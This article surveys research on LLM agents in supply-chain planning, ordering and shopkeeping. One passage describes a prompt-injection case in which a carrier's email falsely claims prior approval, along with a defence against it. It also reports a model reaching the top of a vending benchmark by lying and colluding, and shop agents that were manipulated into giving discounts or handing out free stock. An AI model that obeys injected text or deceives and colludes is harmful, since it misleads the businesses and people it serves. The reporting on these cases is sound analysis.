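Their worked example is a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. The solver decides how much to buy, roast and ship so that every shop gets what it needs at the lowest total cost. A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide adds some sample questions with their answers in code, and sends everything to the LLM. The LLM replies with a line of code that amounts to:

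units shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 = 0

A safeguard checks that the code is valid. The solver then recalculates the whole plan with this extra constraint, and the LLM describes the new plan and compares its cost with the old plan's. The company's underlying data stay in its own database and solver, although the results pass through the LLM.

In this design, the LLM interprets the question and the solver finds the best answer. As long as the LLM's code doesn't change the other constraints, the new plan can't require more from a supplier than the supplier has. But the LLM may misinterpret the question, in which case the solver finds the best answer to a question the planner didn't ask. Li and colleagues describe a planner who asks to receive a shipment "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline.

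OptiGuide was tested on five planning problems, including delivery routes and staff assignments. Questions came in sets of usually 10 to 30 closely related variants, and the model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. GPT-4, the best model in the test, passed 59% of the sets without any sample answers and 93% with ten sample answers to questions of the same type. When the samples came from other types of questions, its best score was 84%. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would probably do better.

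Code that runs smoothly but is completely wrong is hard to catch with any model. Li and colleagues saw such code, for example when a name in it did not match the name in the data. A constraint on a supplier that doesn't exist changes nothing, so the solver could return the old plan and the LLM could report that losing the supplier would cost nothing. The safeguard would not detect this error because the code runs.

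### Microsoft's use in cloud hardware

Microsoft uses OptiGuide to plan server deliveries to its more than 400 data centres. For each request, a solver chooses the supplier, the delivery date and the position in the building. Planners check the plan and can change it. Before OptiGuide, answering one what-if question took more than three operators and an engineer.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90% accuracy in use and an estimated 23% saving in the time planners spend investigating the solver's decisions. A related tool compares successive versions of the demand forecast and emails planners an explanation of what changed. This takes minutes instead of about a week. *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management* (Menache, Pathuri and colleagues, 2025) also describes a reduction from days to minutes.

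Microsoft later reported that answers took 2.5 days on average before OptiGuide and now arrive almost immediately. It also reported that delivery cycles now take half as long, saving tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Both of these improvements are for the whole planning system, which replaced manual spreadsheets with a solver. Microsoft does not report the LLM's share separately, and much of the gain may have come from the solver.

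Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe planners using these tools "without human-in-the-loop". The phrase is confusing because planners still review the plan. It refers to removing the engineers who used to act as intermediaries between the planner and the solver.

The same design lets planners change a plan as well as question it. A planner could report that a storm has closed a factory for seven days, and the LLM would pass this to the solver as a new constraint. Simchi-Levi and colleagues were more cautious about letting an LLM write the entire mathematical model. In 2025 they found that an LLM could do this for simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and they had no good way to check the result.

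*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for freight. The LLM helps specify the problem, and separate checks establish whether the plan is feasible and what it costs with the actual fleet. Microsoft has since added CargoPilot, an agent that compares routes, costs, transit times and carbon emissions. According to Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*, CargoPilot recommends shipment options, and the company aims to have more than 100 supply chain agents by the end of 2026.

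### Letting the model choose

Other researchers remove the solver and let the LLM decide. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tests agents this way in a simulated company that ships goods through the Suez corridor. Each week, the agent reads a situation report and a news bulletin. It can pay 15 per unit to fly goods past a blocked port, and it must place exactly one order, choosing the quantity itself and giving a written reason. Microsoft's project with MIT uses agents of this type, and its page reports both savings of up to 40% and "unpredictable behaviour".

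An agent can choose a carrier the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with 50 shippers and 20 trucking companies over 30 days. Each shipper was an LLM agent with one load a day to send. The agent read a list of carriers with their prices and reliability scores, and ranked its top three. The platform then offered the load to those three in order until one had room.

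On the first day, 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents ranked the same carrier first, and Claude and Gemini agents also chose it most often. In the market the researchers illustrate, one carrier combined a low price with high reliability, so it was a sensible choice for any one shipper, but it could not carry everyone's loads. A fixed scoring formula produced the same crowding, so the problem is not limited to language models. It arises when many companies choose by the same method, and it could become common if most of them rely on a few models.

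Ezaki and colleagues then tried several remedies. Neither mixing models from different vendors nor shuffling the list had a clear effect. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity, which they had lacked before, reduced the concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

### Agents that negotiate for different companies

The late-truck agent worked for one company, but many logistics decisions need a supplier or customer to agree. Jannelli and colleagues simulated three companies in a supply chain, each with its own LLM agent deciding how much to order. Deliveries took two periods, final customers wanted between 0 and 20 units at a time, and the code stopped any agent from ordering more than 100 units.

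The researchers compared five set-ups. In the first four, an agent worked alone, received information from its neighbour, used a forecasting tool, or had both the information and the tool. In the fifth, neighbouring agents negotiated. Their two forecasts set the ends of a range, and they exchanged messages for three rounds before agreeing on a quantity, mostly one near the average. The supplier usually gave way to the agent nearer the customer.

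This table shows the total cost for the whole chain with two models from Google. The first two rows involve no LLM.

| How each company set its orders | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An (s, S) rule | 159,094 | 159,094 |
| The forecast, used directly as the order | 16,645 | 16,645 |
| LLM alone | 221,532 | 172,624 |
| LLM with a neighbour's information | 80,822 | 116,508 |
| LLM with the forecast | 15,967 | 16,645 |
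| LLM with both | 25,947 | 13,431 |
| Negotiation between LLMs | 12,790 | 15,393 |

Most of the improvement came from the forecast, a simple straight-line projection of past demand. Both models alone did worse than the (s, S) rule. With the forecast, Gemini Pro's cost matched the forecast-only cost to the last digit, so the model probably copied the forecast's number. Negotiation beat the forecast by 23% with Flash and 8% with Pro, but the researchers used a single demand pattern and apparently ran each set-up once, so differences of this size could easily be luck.

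In a second set of runs, the goal was to reduce the bullwhip effect. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each company's orders by the average order, multiplied the three results together, and treated the effect as negligible if the score was below 1. The (s, S) rule scored 66. Negotiation scored 0.26 with Pro and 0.51 with Flash, although Flash did better when it worked alone, scoring 0.37.

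The steadier orders were expensive. Negotiating Flash agents ran up costs of 213,657, almost 17 times as much as when they aimed for low cost. The tool they used this time probably explains why. It was a standard formula for the size of an order:

order = √(2 × average demand × ordering cost / holding cost)

The researchers set both costs to 1. If average demand is 10 units per period, the formula gives √20, or about 4.5 units. A company that orders this amount every period keeps its orders very steady but buys less than half of what its customers want. The agents negotiated over numbers from an unsuitable tool, and reaching agreement did not correct them. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that such systems still need a human in the loop.

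Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on a harder problem, in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller. Nine models bargained over a quantity and a payment in 9,840 negotiations, and 98.9% ended in agreement. The negotiations took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

More worryingly, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. The researchers had deliberately left out guardrails, and a simple program that calculates the profit before signing would catch these contracts.

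The choice of vendor also affected how buyers and sellers split the joint gain. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers received on average 40% of it with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Some of the imbalance came from the conversation itself. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A company that automates its purchasing may therefore get different prices depending on which model it uses and whether the agents can converse or only exchange numerical offers.

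### What reading text adds, and what it costs

Contracts are one of the clearest cases where an LLM's ability to read is useful. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a carmaker with thousands of suppliers and several contracts with each. Some contracts promised a discount on large orders but were so complex that buyers often failed to claim it. An LLM found the discount clauses, and the company saved millions of dollars.

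Reading also helps an agent deal with situations that no one planned for, even if all it does is recognise that it needs help. Amazon's ticket agent passed 2.2% of tickets to staff because they fell outside the written procedure. With fixed rules, someone would have had to list those exceptions in advance.

But understanding a message is different from knowing how much to do about it. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, gave agents in a simulated supply chain a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing a port for three days. The importer normally received 4 units a day, so its expected loss was:

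0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

The benchmark was a formula that added this buffer at the importer. Chains run by LLM agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as the formula did. Most of them also stocked up at the shop and the wholesaler, which the port did not supply directly. The warning raised average costs for all four models tested, but the increase was statistically significant for only two. The warning slightly reduced costs for the best formula.

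The formula received the 50% as a number, so the probability didn't have to be extracted from text. This suggests that OptiGuide's split might work here, with an LLM extracting the probability from the forecast and a formula setting the order.

Another drawback is that an LLM's output can vary. The reorder rule always gives the same answer for the same stock level, while an LLM given the same email twice may book a van one time and not the other. An LLM can also invent facts. The late-truck agent might write that 90 cartons are free when the WMS never returned that figure, or quote a late charge that isn't in the contract. The program that carries out the command can recheck the stock in the WMS, but it can't easily check the agent's reading of a contract.

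Text from outsiders poses a different risk, usually called prompt injection. The model receives both its instructions and the carrier's email as text, and it cannot always tell its own company's commands from a stranger's sentences. Suppose the carrier's email said that the café chain had already approved an express van from the same carrier for $295. An agent that acted on this would pay $15 more than necessary, and the $300 limit would not prevent the booking.

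One defence is to have a separate model, with no access to tools, read the email and return only the truck's number and new arrival time. The false claim then never reaches the agent that books the van, but neither does anything useful the carrier wrote, such as an offer to move the cartons to another truck.

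## Do language-model agents manage stock better than people or formulas?

Researchers have tested how well language-model agents manage stock mostly in simulated supply chains. Good agents usually incur lower costs than students playing the same game, but usually higher costs than simple ordering formulas.

### The Beer Game

Most of these tests use some version of the Beer Game, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT more than sixty years ago and business schools still teach. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. All four try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

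In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to LLM agents. They told the retailer agent that an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

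Demand changes only once, but the delay makes even that hard to handle. Suppose the retailer has 12 cases when demand doubles and immediately starts ordering 8 a week. The next three deliveries still contain only 4 cases each, so the stock runs out:

12 − 3 × 4 = 0

To get back to 12 cases, the retailer needs to order 12 extra cases once. But those cases take three weeks to arrive, and a player who looks only at the empty shelf may order the extra 12 every week until they do:

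3 × 12 = 36

The retailer ends up with 24 cases too many, which cost $12 a week to store, and the wholesaler has seen three inflated orders in a row. Researchers call this mistake underweighting the supply line, the stock a company has ordered but not yet received. In a 1989 experiment that Joo and colleagues use as a reference, John Sterman estimated that human players took only 34% of the supply line into account. An order-up-to policy avoids the mistake because it subtracts everything already on order when calculating a new order.

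### Agents against students

Long and colleagues ran each set-up of their agents 30 times and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who had played the game in 12 teams. The student teams' costs over 20 weeks averaged 3,207. Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 728 without any tuning (77% less), and GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 (33% less).

The researchers then told every agent the current week's customer demand and capped its spending. With both changes, three models had costs 50% to 80% lower than the students'. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article on the same project, reported a maximum reduction of 67% and did not include Qwen.

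These percentages depend heavily on a few high-cost teams. The student average covers 11 teams, with costs from 696 to 8,785. The median team spent 1,735, and seven of the 11 had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's untuned average. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because its cost was 208,920. Including it would have raised the student average to about 20,350 and increased GPT-5 mini's saving from 33% to 89%.

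The table compares the agents' average costs over 20 weeks with both the average and the median team.

| Agents | Average cost | Against the average team (3,207) | Against the median team (1,735) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, untuned | 7,093 | 121% higher | 309% higher |
| GPT-5 mini, untuned | 2,142 | 33% lower | 23% higher |
| GPT-5 mini, tuned | 1,596 | 50% lower | 8% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick, untuned | 2,080 | 35% lower | 20% higher |
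| Llama 4 Maverick, tuned | 1,063 | 67% lower | 39% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B, untuned | 728 | 77% lower | 58% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B, tuned | 652 | 80% lower | 62% lower |

The comparison in the last column slightly disfavors the agents because their averages include some bad runs. Qwen still clearly beats a typical student team, while GPT-5 mini does so only narrowly and only after tuning.

Seven of the teams played to week 25, and costs from that longer game can't be compared with those in the table. The untuned models' average costs in the longer game were 3,927 for GPT-5 mini, 4,026 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1,585 for Qwen. Long and colleagues give the student average as 6,739, although the six results they count average about 6,239. The best of those six teams had a cost of 1,583, almost the same as Qwen's average.

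Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced managers did about as well as students in the Beer Game, so the use of students probably matters little. The bigger problem is that people in general do badly at the game. Teachers use it because it reliably produces the bullwhip effect, even among players who know about it. A company that already orders with software also needs to know whether an agent would beat that software.

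### Model, data and wording

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's cost by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 Maverick cut it by 82%. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

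Qwen's result may not fit that explanation. The detailed results label its runs "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct", an older, non-reasoning model. The label may be a mistake, but if it is right, the cheapest agents in the experiment did not use this kind of reasoning.

More information did not always help. A coordinating agent that could see the whole chain passed selected figures to the other agents but made no decisions itself. When it shared the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. When it shared five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the stronger models did worse than with the current week's figure alone.

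Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted the stronger models. Another possible reason is that demand in this game changes only once, so an analysis of past swings describes a risk that no longer exists. If so, the same analysis might be useful to a shop whose sales keep varying.

The wording of the goal also affected costs. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 33%. Among more advanced models, the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, and lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15%, although Long and colleagues call the effect on these models negligible. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test its old prompt again.

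### Agents against formulas

According to the earlier article, the newer models also did well because they often applied the order-up-to policy, whereas older models often couldn't give a coherent reason for their orders. If a good agent succeeds by working out this policy for itself, it makes sense to compare its costs with the policy's, but Long and colleagues' cost tables list only students and language models.

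Joo and colleagues did compare agents with the policy. Their typhoon experiment, in which agents ordered too much after a storm warning, also included runs with no warning and an open port. Daily demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and all the agents knew this. The researchers ran each chain for 40 days on the same ten sequences of demand. They also ran a human-like rule based on how Sterman's players ordered on average.

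| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Against the formula | Against the human-like rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to formula | 593 | – | 54% lower |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 4% higher | 52% lower |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 16% higher | 47% lower |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 44% higher | 34% lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 77% higher | 18% lower |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | 116% higher | – |

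Every model had lower costs than the human-like rule and higher costs than the formula. Terra saved 52% compared with the human-like rule, but a company already using the formula would pay 4% more after switching to Terra. In these runs, the agents' orders did not vary more than customer demand. Opus and Sonnet cost more mainly because they held more stock.

The comparison probably favors the formula. Joo and colleagues chose its stock targets by testing many levels on 400 other sequences of the same kind of demand, and few real warehouses know their future demand that well. The agents also ran at a low reasoning setting. The human-like rule comes from a weekly game with different demand, so it is only a rough stand-in for people.

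The typhoon raised the agents' average costs by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, even though they could read the warning, which should have given them an advantage. Only the Opus and Sonnet increases were significant, and both chains did worse on all ten sequences. On the same sequences, the typhoon's expected cost was only 28 for a chain run by the formula without a warning, so Sonnet's response to the warning cost about six times as much.

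Acting on the warning could save little money. A formula that added the importer's full expected loss to its stock target only broke even over 1,000 sequences. Adding half the expected loss worked best and lowered costs by about 1%.

The timing of Sonnet's extra orders made things worse. Goods took four days to arrive, the first warning came on day 11 and the port closed on day 17, so orders placed in response to the warning had to go in on day 11 or 12 to arrive before the closure. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on those two days. It then kept ordering extra during the closure, and its wholesaler used up the importer's stock. In runs where the storm closed the port, the importer's backlog was three times as large with the warning as without it. Joo and colleagues note that the agents had to order every day, so they placed another extra order each day the warning was in force,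 like the beer retailer who orders the same 12 cases three times.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) also compared agents with formulas, using a supply chain adapted from a classroom game about running a factory. Four agents each ran a company with $2,500 in cash, no credit and a limit of one 60-unit truck per order. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, and an order normally took three periods to arrive. Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, over 12 periods, in normal conditions and with a fire that stopped the top supplier's production for three periods.

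The baselines for the LLM agents were two short programs. One was an order-up-to policy that updated its forecast every period, and the other ordered whatever its customer had just ordered. The score was final cash plus the value of remaining stock. The whole chain scored lower with LLM agents than with the programs in five of the six cases. The exception was GLM without the fire.

Customers hardly noticed, because the agents met at least 94% of demand in every game. The problem was that the agents ordered in bursts. One typical retailer run by Luna placed these orders:

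0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0

This game had no fixed fee per order that would justify ordering in large lots. Yet DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for the order-up-to program. The variance of the LLM retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the companies further up the chain often saw much larger swings.

The formulas also differed from each other. Without the fire, the order-up-to program's orders varied more at each step up the chain, and by the time they reached the supplier their variance was 41 times that of customer demand. This happened because the program kept revising its forecast, as the coffee-filter shop did in the earlier bullwhip example. The program that copied its customer's order added almost no variance. It suited a game in which every company started with two periods' worth of stock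 and average demand never changed, but a company that only copies orders can't rebuild its stock after a bad week.

### How far the MANGO results can be trusted

Amar reports that in the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to DeepSeek and 8 of the calls to Luna failed, some because the service limited the number of requests per minute. The game treated every failed call as an order for zero units, which made the orders look more erratic and counted as breaking a rule. Amar raised the limit on answer length, slowed the requests and ran both models again. Seven DeepSeek calls still failed because the model used its entire allowance on hidden reasoning and gave no answer.

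A company that uses such agents needs to guard against the same error. If the model doesn't respond, the ordering system must not record a decision to buy nothing.

Fixing the calls did not make the results stable. Luna had no failed calls in its fire games in either round, so Amar could compare them directly. With the same customer demand and prompts, the swings at the supplier rose from 8 times the variance of demand in the first round to 134 times in the second. The fire seemed to make little difference to Luna's factory in the first round, but seemed to multiply the swings by six in the second.

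In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the copying program at every company, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than the order-up-to program. Amar does not list the lower overall scores among the findings that held in both rounds, and GLM was run only once. The five cases out of six are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the typhoon study and with the earlier experiment by Jannelli and colleagues, in which LLMs working alone did worse than an (s, S) rule.

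None of these studies compares an agent with a learned replenishment model like Amazon's or Alibaba's. Such a model would probably be harder to beat than a textbook formula, because Amazon's outperformed the company's own formula in a randomised trial.

### Human ordering habits in language models

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looked for human mistakes in the orders of DeepSeek and GPT agents playing a 20-period Beer Game. The bullwhip effect appeared even though everyone knew how demand varied, while a simple program that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip. In every set-up, the agents gave too little weight to stock they had already ordered, as people do.

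The agents' orders varied far less than people's on average, largely because a few extreme results inflated the human averages. The average variance of orders was 8,434 and 1,148 in two human studies, compared with 29 to 58 for the agents. The medians were not far apart, at 20 and 31 for people and 12 to 23 for the agents.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced a single weaker agent with a stronger reasoning model at the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that company's costs fell but the total for the supply chain rose. Each agent's goal was to minimise its own cost, and the stronger model did this better, at its neighbours' expense. Costs were lowest when every company had a stronger model and could see the others' stock and backlog.

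Long and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Sharing stock figures gave their agents little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two experiments used different models, goals and demand patterns, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. A company would have to test whether sharing data helps in its own supply chain.

The typhoon study suggests that the supply-line mistake is expensive and that some models make it much less than others. Terra took 69% to 90% of its supply line into account, depending on the company, while Sonnet took at most 27%, less than Sterman's human players. Terra's chain had the lowest costs of the four LLM chains, and Sonnet's had the highest. Four models are too few to prove that the mistake caused the higher costs. Joo and colleagues propose testing this directly by showing each agent its inventory position, the figure a reorder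 rule uses, in the prompt.

Language models show other human habits too. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions. In one, people ordered more stock when they paid for it themselves than when their customers financed it, and so did the models. The models' biases usually ran in the same direction as people's, but their answers were distributed differently. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, so newer agents may behave differently.

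Given these results, it is risky to assume that an agent will correct a buyer's bad habits. It is also risky to test a new ordering system on buyers simulated by LLMs, because the test could miss the rare, extreme orders that do the most damage.

### A real shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small shop for real customers, who, unlike simulated ones, could haggle. The shop, in the company's San Francisco office, had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

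In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the agent's instructions. Under them, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It had storage space for about 30 of each product and was warned not to order far more.

Anthropic reports that the agent handled basic stock control, monitoring its inventory and ordering more when products ran low. When employees asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it also quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products, which no reorder rule can do.

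The shop still lost money, largely because of its prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online.

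It also gave in to customers who asked for discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one employee questioned this, the agent announced it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then moved the agent to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and made the inventory system show what each item had cost. The agent could now collect payment before it ordered a special item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed because the better models arrived alongside the others. People did most of the learning, by studying the agent's mistakes and rewriting its tools and instructions.

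Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

Even in the improved shop, a person had to check each purchase because the agent had no access to a payment system. The agent was also still easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. In a separate test at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded a vending machine agent to give away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

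Newer models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending machine for a year and ranks the models by their final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The ranking includes only models, so it can't show whether a competent shopkeeper would earn more.

An agent may also earn a high balance through conduct that a real company could not accept. LampLighter's forum post *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 reached the top of the ranking in July partly by lying and colluding.

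Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. It gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy first two weeks, but curiosity about the place may explain most of that trade.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. By September it had few customers and was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's summary of a reporter's visit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote the company. Without a similar shop under a human manager, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the agent's decisions and how much from opening a shop that few people needed.

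Luna also managed staff, and in August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and that someone had to remind it of the rules before the dismissal.

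## Why do the same agents give different results from run to run, and what steadies them?

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week Beer Game 30 times with each of three models. The prompts, the delays and the customers' purchases were the same every time, but the costs varied widely.

| Untrained agents | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
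| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A company runs its supply chain only once, so a good average over 30 attempts is little help if the company gets the worst one. People are inconsistent too. Student teams playing the same game had costs ranging from 1,583 to 14,755, excluding the most expensive team.

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one partly at random. The same stock figures can therefore lead an agent to order 8 cases in one run and 12 in the next.

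### How small differences grow

Even a difference of four cases matters because it affects orders further up the chain. The wholesaler has to respond to the retailer's order, the distributor to the wholesaler's, and so on. Long and colleagues call it agent bullwhip when differences between repeated runs of the same agents, facing the same demand, grow over time and from one stage of the chain to the next.

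The ordinary bullwhip effect compares different weeks of one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across many games. For two neighbouring companies, the measure is:

ratio = run-to-run variance of the supplier's order / run-to-run variance of its customer's order

A ratio above 1 means that the differences between runs grow at that step. If the ratio is 2 for the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory, the factory's variance is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the retailer's. So if the standard deviation of the retailer's order for a given week is 2 cases across runs, the factory's is 2 × √8, or about 5.7 cases.

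Qwen's orders followed this pattern. In week 15, the retailer ordered nearly the same amount in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's orders varied widely.

The differences also grew from week to week within each company, and the agents did not become steadier with practice. An order that is four cases too large leaves extra stock a few weeks later, which changes the company's next orders. By then, the supplier has also changed its own orders.

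### Separating demand from the agents' choices

In a real supply chain, orders also vary because customers buy different amounts. Long and colleagues separate the two causes with a standard rule of probability:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand pattern

Suppose a quiet month and a busy month are equally likely. In a quiet month an agent orders 6 or 10 cases with equal chance, and in a busy month 14 or 22. The average orders are 8 and 18, and the variance between them is 25. The variance within each month is 4 for the quiet month and 16 for the busy one, which averages 10. The total variance is therefore 35, of which 25 comes from demand and 10 from the agent's inconsistency.

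The usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts, mainly reduce the part caused by demand. They do not make the agent more consistent.

Long and colleagues isolated that inconsistency by having customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, a little at the retailer and much more upstream and in later weeks. The standard game also has identical demand in every run, so differences between its runs already come from the agents. The new test showed that agents can become unstable even without a jump in demand.

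A simplified mathematical model shows how small random errors make orders vary. Each company follows an order-up-to policy but makes a small random error in its target. If the target is 5 cases too high this week, the order is 5 cases too large. Next week the target returns to normal and the order is 5 cases too small. Each error affects two orders, so the variance of the orders is at least twice the variance of the errors.

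The supplier reads these swings as changes in demand and adjusts its own forecast and target. This multiplies their variance by an average factor of:

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight of the newest order in the forecast. With a target of four weeks and a very cautious forecast in which the newest order has a weight of only 5%, Γ is about 1.44. Each company also adds its own errors. If these errors are equally large at every company, the order variance from retailer to factory is at least 2, 4.9, 9.0 and 15.0 times the variance of a single error. The factory's minimum is 7.5 times the retailer's, even though new orders barely change the forecasts.

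The model shows that small errors are enough to cause the effect, but it cannot predict how large the effect would be in a real supply chain because it treats errors as independent and allows negative orders.

### Asking the model many times

A common way to get steadier answers from an LLM is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the runs still differed substantially and produced extreme orders. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

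If most answers contain the same systematic error, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring stock already on order, a vote will select it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives the general rule that when a wrong answer is the most common one, extra samples only make it look more certain.

This explains why voting does not improve bad orders, but it doesn't fully explain why the runs still differ, since a mistake that always won the vote would produce the same bad order every time. The runs may differ because some decisions are close. Suppose the model orders 8 cases with a probability of 70% and 12 with a probability of 30%. A vote among 100 answers almost always gives 8. But if the probabilities are 52% and 48%, the less likely order still wins about a third of the time. The chain then amplifies the difference.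 Removing the randomness might not help much in a real warehouse, because stock figures are rarely identical twice and a difference of one case could change a close decision.

Voting also does little for other tasks that take several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each answer 200 research questions ten times, using search tools. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. An early wrong step often led the agent to the same wrong answer across runs.

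Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning. When the agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, to 87–88%, but 38% to 46% of the questions went unanswered.

A company could use the same check for purchasing by running the agent three times, placing the order if the quantities were close, and sending it to a planner if they were not. The check would miss mistakes that the agent makes consistently, which affected 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's tasks. The check would also need testing on orders, because several order quantities may be equally reasonable, while a question has one right answer.

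### Training on the whole supply chain

If the model lacks a sound ordering policy, post-training (further training of an existing model for a particular task) may give it one. Long and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each decision against others made in the same position.

First, copies of Qwen-3 4B play a group of complete games, filling all four roles. For each order, a program adds up the company's costs from that week to the end of the game. It then compares this total with the same company's costs from the same week onwards in the other games:

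score = (group average cost − cost in this game) / spread of the costs

The spread is the standard deviation of the costs within the group. Suppose the retailer's remaining costs from week 5 are 90, 110, 150 and 250 in four games. The average is 150, the standard deviation is about 61.6, and the scores are about +0.97, +0.65, 0 and −1.62. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to orders with positive scores and less likely to produce the text that led to orders with negative scores. Training also penalizes large departures from the original model. The process then repeats with new games.

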